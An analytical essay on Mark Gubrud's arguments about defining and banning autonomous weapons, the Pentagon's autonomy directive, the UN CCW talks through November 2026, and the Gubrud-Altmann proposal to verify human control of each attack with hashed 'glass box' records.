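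Scharre and Horowitz's stronger objection was that weapons like this are old. In the Second World War, Germany had a torpedo called the Wren that could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If the Wren was an autonomous weapon, they argued, then "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the fuss was about the future, and that the new missile gave a glimpse of it.

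That is a fair answer to the charge of fussing, but if the torpedo and the missile are both autonomous, autonomy alone cannot be the reason to ban one and tolerate the other. A treaty would need another test, such as how widely a weapon searches or how much it computes on the way to its target.

### Autonomy without mystery

Gubrud proposed an approach he called "autonomy without mystery", under which any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. If it does what its owners intended, he wrote, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". He agreed with his colleague Heather Roff that the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons was "a distinction without a difference".

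The definition covers many weapons that militaries already rely on, including missiles launched before their sensors are in range of the target. Gubrud admitted that nobody could plausibly propose banning them all. A treaty could exempt old weapons, as in "No guns allowed, except for antiques", but he preferred to list the classes of weapon that would stay legal and set conditions for them.

| Type of weapon | What Gubrud proposed |
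|---|---|
| Missiles that hunt for their targets, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and the cancelled LOCAAS | Ban them, or at least set strict limits on their numbers and capabilities |
| Autonomous weapons that look for general classes of target, or that prioritise targets according to the situation | Never allow them |
| Automated defences against incoming munitions | Allow them under human supervision, with a limited range and no autonomous return fire |
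| "Nearly autonomous" weapons, which do most of the work but wait for a person to approve the attack | Allow them if an accountable operator takes deliberate action at each decision |
| Landmines, and missiles that steer themselves to map coordinates | Leave them out, since other treaties have addressed them |

For nearly autonomous weapons, Gubrud wanted the operator to choose between possible targets and then confirm that what the sensors had detected was the target selected earlier. A missile that identifies its target ship while out of contact with its operators could not meet the second condition. To meet it, the missile would need a working communications link during its final approach, when the enemy would be trying hardest to jam the link. Gubrud also wanted an encrypted record of each decision, so that inspectors could check that a person had made it.

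The main advantage of Gubrud's definition is that it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Under the directive, the Pentagon classifies its own weapons by what it decides they are for. Gubrud's definition depends on whether a person has to do anything after activating the weapon, and other governments could at least argue about that with evidence.

The drawback is that the list of exceptions, rather than the definition, then determines what the treaty bans, and every country will want its own weapons on that list. Even Gubrud's rule against looking for general classes of target immediately needs an exception for systems that shoot down incoming rockets, since incoming rockets are a general class. The status of ordinary homing missiles is also unclear. They find their targets by themselves, so they could count as hunters, but they are among the existing weapons he did not expect to ban.

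Human Rights Watch had avoided part of this problem by defining the term more narrowly. It regarded missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome as automatic rather than autonomous, since they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. Campaigners using this definition don't have to ask for an exception for such systems, but governments can call other weapons automatic too, which leads back to the kind of argument Gubrud wanted to end.

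Gubrud expected "bargaining and compromise", and thought that drawing a line somewhere mattered more than where countries drew it. This is hard to reconcile with his argument a year later that countries unable to agree on a simple ban would be unlikely to agree on complicated rules. His own proposed ban has quite complicated rules. Negotiators could probably agree to allow defences against rockets, which few people want to prohibit. Agreeing on the anti-ship missile would be much harder, because the United States was about to deploy it.

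### What has changed since

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, by then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still requires three officials to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, although the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the chairman, and the group of under secretaries differs between the two stages. Human Rights Watch found that the directive kept essentially the same definition of an autonomous weapon and still let officials waive the review in urgent cases.

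Some of the changes tighten the policy. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now needs senior approval, and an approved autonomous weapon must be approved again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. Attacks must also stay within a geographic area that fits the commander's intentions. But the directive still exempts semi-autonomous weapons, provided nobody intends them to operate autonomously.

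Other changes loosen it. Supervised autonomous weapons can now defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without senior approval, as long as they attack only equipment. The department also removed several references to "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

It is hard to tell how the rules work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Gubrud's worry about the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has nonetheless proved justified. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.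 It recommends tightening the definitions rather than replacing them.

The Pentagon may be about to change the policy further. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a hasty revision might cut testing short or reduce the role of human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, which it aims to have operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

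In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement and oblige the Pentagon to record how its systems select targets. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

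Outside the United States, the debate has moved towards something like Gubrud's method. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its position in June 2026 in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. It describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", a definition about as broad as Gubrud's, and says that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or target people directly. It would restrict the rest by type of target and by the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. Human Rights Watch now also favours a mixture of prohibitions and regulations.

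Gubrud wanted to ban missiles that hunt for warships, whereas the ICRC's proposal might only restrict those that were predictable enough, because they do not directly target the people on board. He had written in 2012 that the strongest pressure for an arms race would come from machines confronting other machines, and a treaty that mainly protects people from being targeted could leave many of those machines legal.

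## What did he bring to the UN talks in Geneva, and could a ban be verified?

Gubrud's documented part in the Geneva talks consists of one speech and one technical proposal. The speech mostly repeated what ICRAC had said a year earlier. The proposal, which he and Jürgen Altmann wrote before the talks began, is more original and describes how inspectors could check that a person, not software, had chosen a weapon's target.

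### The speech

The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots registered 40 people from 12 organisations. *Report on Activities*, by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2014), reproduces the list the campaign gave the UN on 1 May, which includes Gubrud as one of ten people from ICRAC. Because the list was submitted before the meeting, it shows that he planned to attend but doesn't confirm that he did.

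Gubrud gave none of the three speeches that ICRAC posted from that week. Altmann read the *ICRAC opening statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, Heather Roff spoke on legal issues two days later, and Frank Sauer delivered the *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*.

Gubrud spoke for ICRAC on 13 April 2015, according to *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which gives his name as "Mr. Mark Grubrud". ICRAC spoke again on 15, 16 and 17 April, but the list does not name the speakers, so those statements cannot be credited to him. Other people spoke for the committee in later years, including Roser Martínez Quirante in 2018 and Peter Asaro in 2019, according to ICRAC's website.

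In his speech, Gubrud asked governments to move towards a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons, and to build consensus for negotiating a binding treaty. He wanted them to explicitly require "meaningful human control". Campaigners use this phrase to mean that an informed and accountable person decides on each use of force, rather than just approving a machine's choice.

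He also urged delegates to consider "sub-lethal" weapons, which could still cause unnecessary suffering, and to think about "domestic policing, border control and internal law enforcement" as well as war. These domestic uses went beyond the forum's focus on weapons of armed conflict. ICRAC later told the UN Secretary-General that a CCW agreement would probably fail to address its human rights concerns, and asked for talks in the General Assembly.

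Altmann had made the same points about sub-lethal weapons and policing in 2014, in almost the same words, so they were the committee's demands rather than Gubrud's own. Gubrud left out Altmann's "grave concerns" about whether the technology could comply with international law and relied mainly on the danger to peace and security. That change fits his doubts about the legal argument, but several people may have worked on the text, and someone may have just wanted it shorter.

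### The objection about software

Some delegates had begun to ask whether anyone could verify a ban. Gubrud (2014) tried to answer them in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post he wrote with Altmann, before "a persistent canard" took hold. The page is dated 14 April 2014, but the year may be a mistake. The post refers to an "ongoing" CCW meeting, and there was one on 14 April 2015 but not on that day in 2014. Gubrud and Altmann also say they worked on their 2013 paper "two years ago", though they could have started that work in 2012.

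The objection to verification is that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft running different software. Inspectors would have to read the code, which no military is likely to allow. Even well-written code is hard to interpret, and a state violating the ban could disguise or encrypt it. Inspecting the hardware would not help much either. A weapon with no cockpit and no communications link is presumably autonomous, but one with a link may still be able to attack without using it.

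Gubrud and Altmann agreed that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such might be impractical, and proposed verifying human control instead. A state can keep evidence that a particular person ordered a particular attack and show it to inspectors if they ask, whereas nobody can prove that an arsenal contains no hidden program. They still wanted the treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, and saw human control as the way to enforce the ban. They traced the idea to the Berlin Statement.

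### What the treaty would require

Gubrud and Altmann had set out the details in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* in May 2013, a year before the first meeting in Geneva. They pointed out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But they thought a ban on autonomous weapons would need such measures, because the military advantage of cheating might be large and the change from remote control to autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

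Under their proposed convention, states would promise not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons that can select and attack targets autonomously. Whenever a robotic weapon used force, lethal or not, an accountable person would have to select the target and decide to attack it. National laws would punish violations and require soldiers and citizens to report them. States would also declare any existing weapons they had to destroy.

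Each attack would need a commander and an operator, who could be the same person. Both would be accountable and could not blame the equipment afterwards. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to judge whether the attack is proportionate. Without it, the commander must hold fire. The operator must control the weapon firmly enough that an unintended attack is nearly impossible, and must otherwise refuse to use it.

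The paper bars the commander from relying on "machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, this would rule out most remotely controlled weapons, since a thermal camera or a radar set processes its data before anyone sees a picture. The authors presumably meant to stop software from interpreting the picture for the commander, but negotiators would have to find better wording.

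A treaty organisation would carry out inspections and investigate suspicious attacks. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted an independent group to monitor compliance, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for the treaties on those weapons.

### How the records would work

For each attack, the weapon's control console would record the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. These codes might be stored on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The state would keep the record because it could contain military secrets.

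A device attached to the console would calculate a hash of the record to prevent the state from changing it later. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one bit gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The device would store the hash with a time stamp for the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann called the pair a "use of force identifier" and the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open to everyone.

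The weapon would also have a glass box, which would detect the weapon firing and store the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Right after the attack, the console would send its identifier to the weapon's glass box as evidence that the two had been in contact. Inspectors would visit periodically to check the boxes and download the codes. Anyone who hacked the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish", the authors wrote.

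Here is an invented example, in which an operator is using an armed drone to watch a road:

- 14:02:10: The operator selects one of two trucks on her screen.
- 14:02:31: She orders the attack. The console saves its record, and its glass box stores the time and a hash that begins with 9f3a.
- 14:02:33: The drone fires a missile. Its glass box stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's data.
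- 14:02:34: The console's identifier reaches the drone's glass box.

Months later, another country alleges that the drone acted by itself. The state hands over its record, and the inspectors calculate its hash and get 9f3a again. The order came two seconds before the launch, and the drone's glass box contains the matching identifier. The inspectors can conclude that the drone fired after receiving an order from that console.

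Suppose instead that the video showed children beside the truck, and the state edited them out before handing it over. The altered video's hash begins with 41c7, so the inspectors know it is not the record the console saved at 14:02:31, though they cannot tell what has changed. The state has to produce the original or explain why it can't.

Suppose the drone's glass box shows another launch at 14:20:05, with no identifier from a console. The link might have failed just after the operator gave the order, in which case the console's glass box should still contain an identifier from a moment before the launch. If it has none, or only one from 14:20:09, there is strong evidence that the drone fired without an order.

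### What the records would miss

The records could show that someone gave an order, but not that the decision was good. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult even to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator who approved whatever the software suggested would leave perfect records. The time stamps would help to expose the worst cases, such as an operator who approved 40 targets in a minute, but they would not show whether the woman in the example spent her 21 seconds studying the truck.

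A hash also proves only that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it, so a record that was false from the start would still match. A state that planned ahead could leave an operator's key in the console, let a program issue the orders and feed staged video to the recorder. Convincing fake video is much easier to make in 2026 than it was in 2013. Inspectors could make this fraud harder by examining the console and its cameras, but that would require more access than the authors hoped to ask for.

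The scheme covers only weapons that states register, since an undeclared drone has no glass box. It also relies on states to hand over their records. A refusal would look bad, but a country in a major war might not care much.

The most serious problem is that the records can expose an autonomous attack only after it has happened, and cannot show that a state is unable to carry one out. A country could obey the treaty for years while keeping autonomous software ready for the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann saw "a significant risk" of such secret preparations. They considered their measures sufficient for weapons meant to attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that strategic threats might need stronger ones. They did not specify these stronger measures, but suggested that states could add them to the treaty later and that national intelligence would help.

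This is a problem for Gubrud because his main argument for a ban was the danger of an arms race and accidental war between major powers, and his verification scheme is weakest in that case. He and Altmann partly answered this by arguing that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. In their later post they wrote more confidently that inspections and intelligence together should be enough to make cheating not worthwhile for any state, but they added no new method to justify that confidence. The argument about testing also works better for new kinds of aircraft than for software, much of which a state could test in simulation.

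### Altmann's defence

The working paper attracted little attention, as its authors admitted. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann observed that verification was still not prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. He reprinted a diagram of the scheme by Gubrud, first shown in 2014 in a presentation to the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. (It is unclear whether Gubrud gave the presentation.)

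Altmann was responding in part to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it also wanted to look for technical solutions. He agreed that inspectors could not confirm in advance that a weapon was unable to attack autonomously. Even if a military let them read the software, it could upload a different version as soon as they left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and guns, but he thought it was too late for one because around 40 countries already had armed drones.

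He therefore defended checks after the fact. Inspectors would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for several months, before asking for it. They could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Altmann expected the extra cost to be negligible, because militaries already record their remotely controlled attacks and the software for calculating hashes is widely used.

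He also covered weapons that destroy themselves when they hit a target, which the 2013 paper had not. Such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would calculate both hashes. This is sensible, but it weakens the scheme because inspectors could no longer compare the console with a separate device on the weapon. This weakness matters more now that armies use many cheap drones that explode on impact.

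Eleven years after the working paper, the scheme was still a concept. Altmann said that the main obstacle was a lack of political will, but he also listed a lot of remaining technical work, including rules for self-destroying weapons, simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

It is also hard to reconcile with some of what ICRAC has asked for. In his 2019 statement, Asaro said that weapons must be designed to be "incapable" of operating without meaningful human control. Such a rule would close the gap that worries Altmann, but by his own account no inspector could verify it.

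### The talks since 2016

At the 2014 meeting, Wareham counted five states that explicitly called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Pakistan said it wanted formal negotiations, not just endless discussions. By April 2024, according to Altmann, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding agreement and ten were opposed. The CCW decides by consensus, so the ten could block an agreement.

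According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the formal expert group in 2016. In 2019 the talks produced nonbinding guidelines. In 2023 the member states asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments to discuss what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair described it as carefully crafted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

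ICRAC's position changed. In 2015 Gubrud had asked on ICRAC's behalf for a ban. In May 2024 ICRAC asked the UN Secretary-General for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons, along the lines the ICRC had proposed. ICRAC still wanted the treaty to cover police and border forces.

On 25 August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly called for new rules but did not ask for a complete ban. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed it to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November.

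That conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, announced that the CCW's 128 parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding.

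The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The result still goes further than the 2023 mandate, because states have now agreed to work on an instrument itself and not only on its possible elements.

Thoni expected the process to determine which weapons to forbid and which to regulate, and that decision will affect how anyone could verify the rules. Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for a treaty that requires a person to decide on every attack, so a launch without a matching order is evidence of a violation. If the new instrument allows some weapons to choose their own targets within a certain area and time, such a launch could be legal. Inspectors would then need to know where the weapon was, how long it had been searching and what kind of target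 it attacked. Glass boxes could probably store this too, but governments would have to agree on the limits before anyone could decide what to record.
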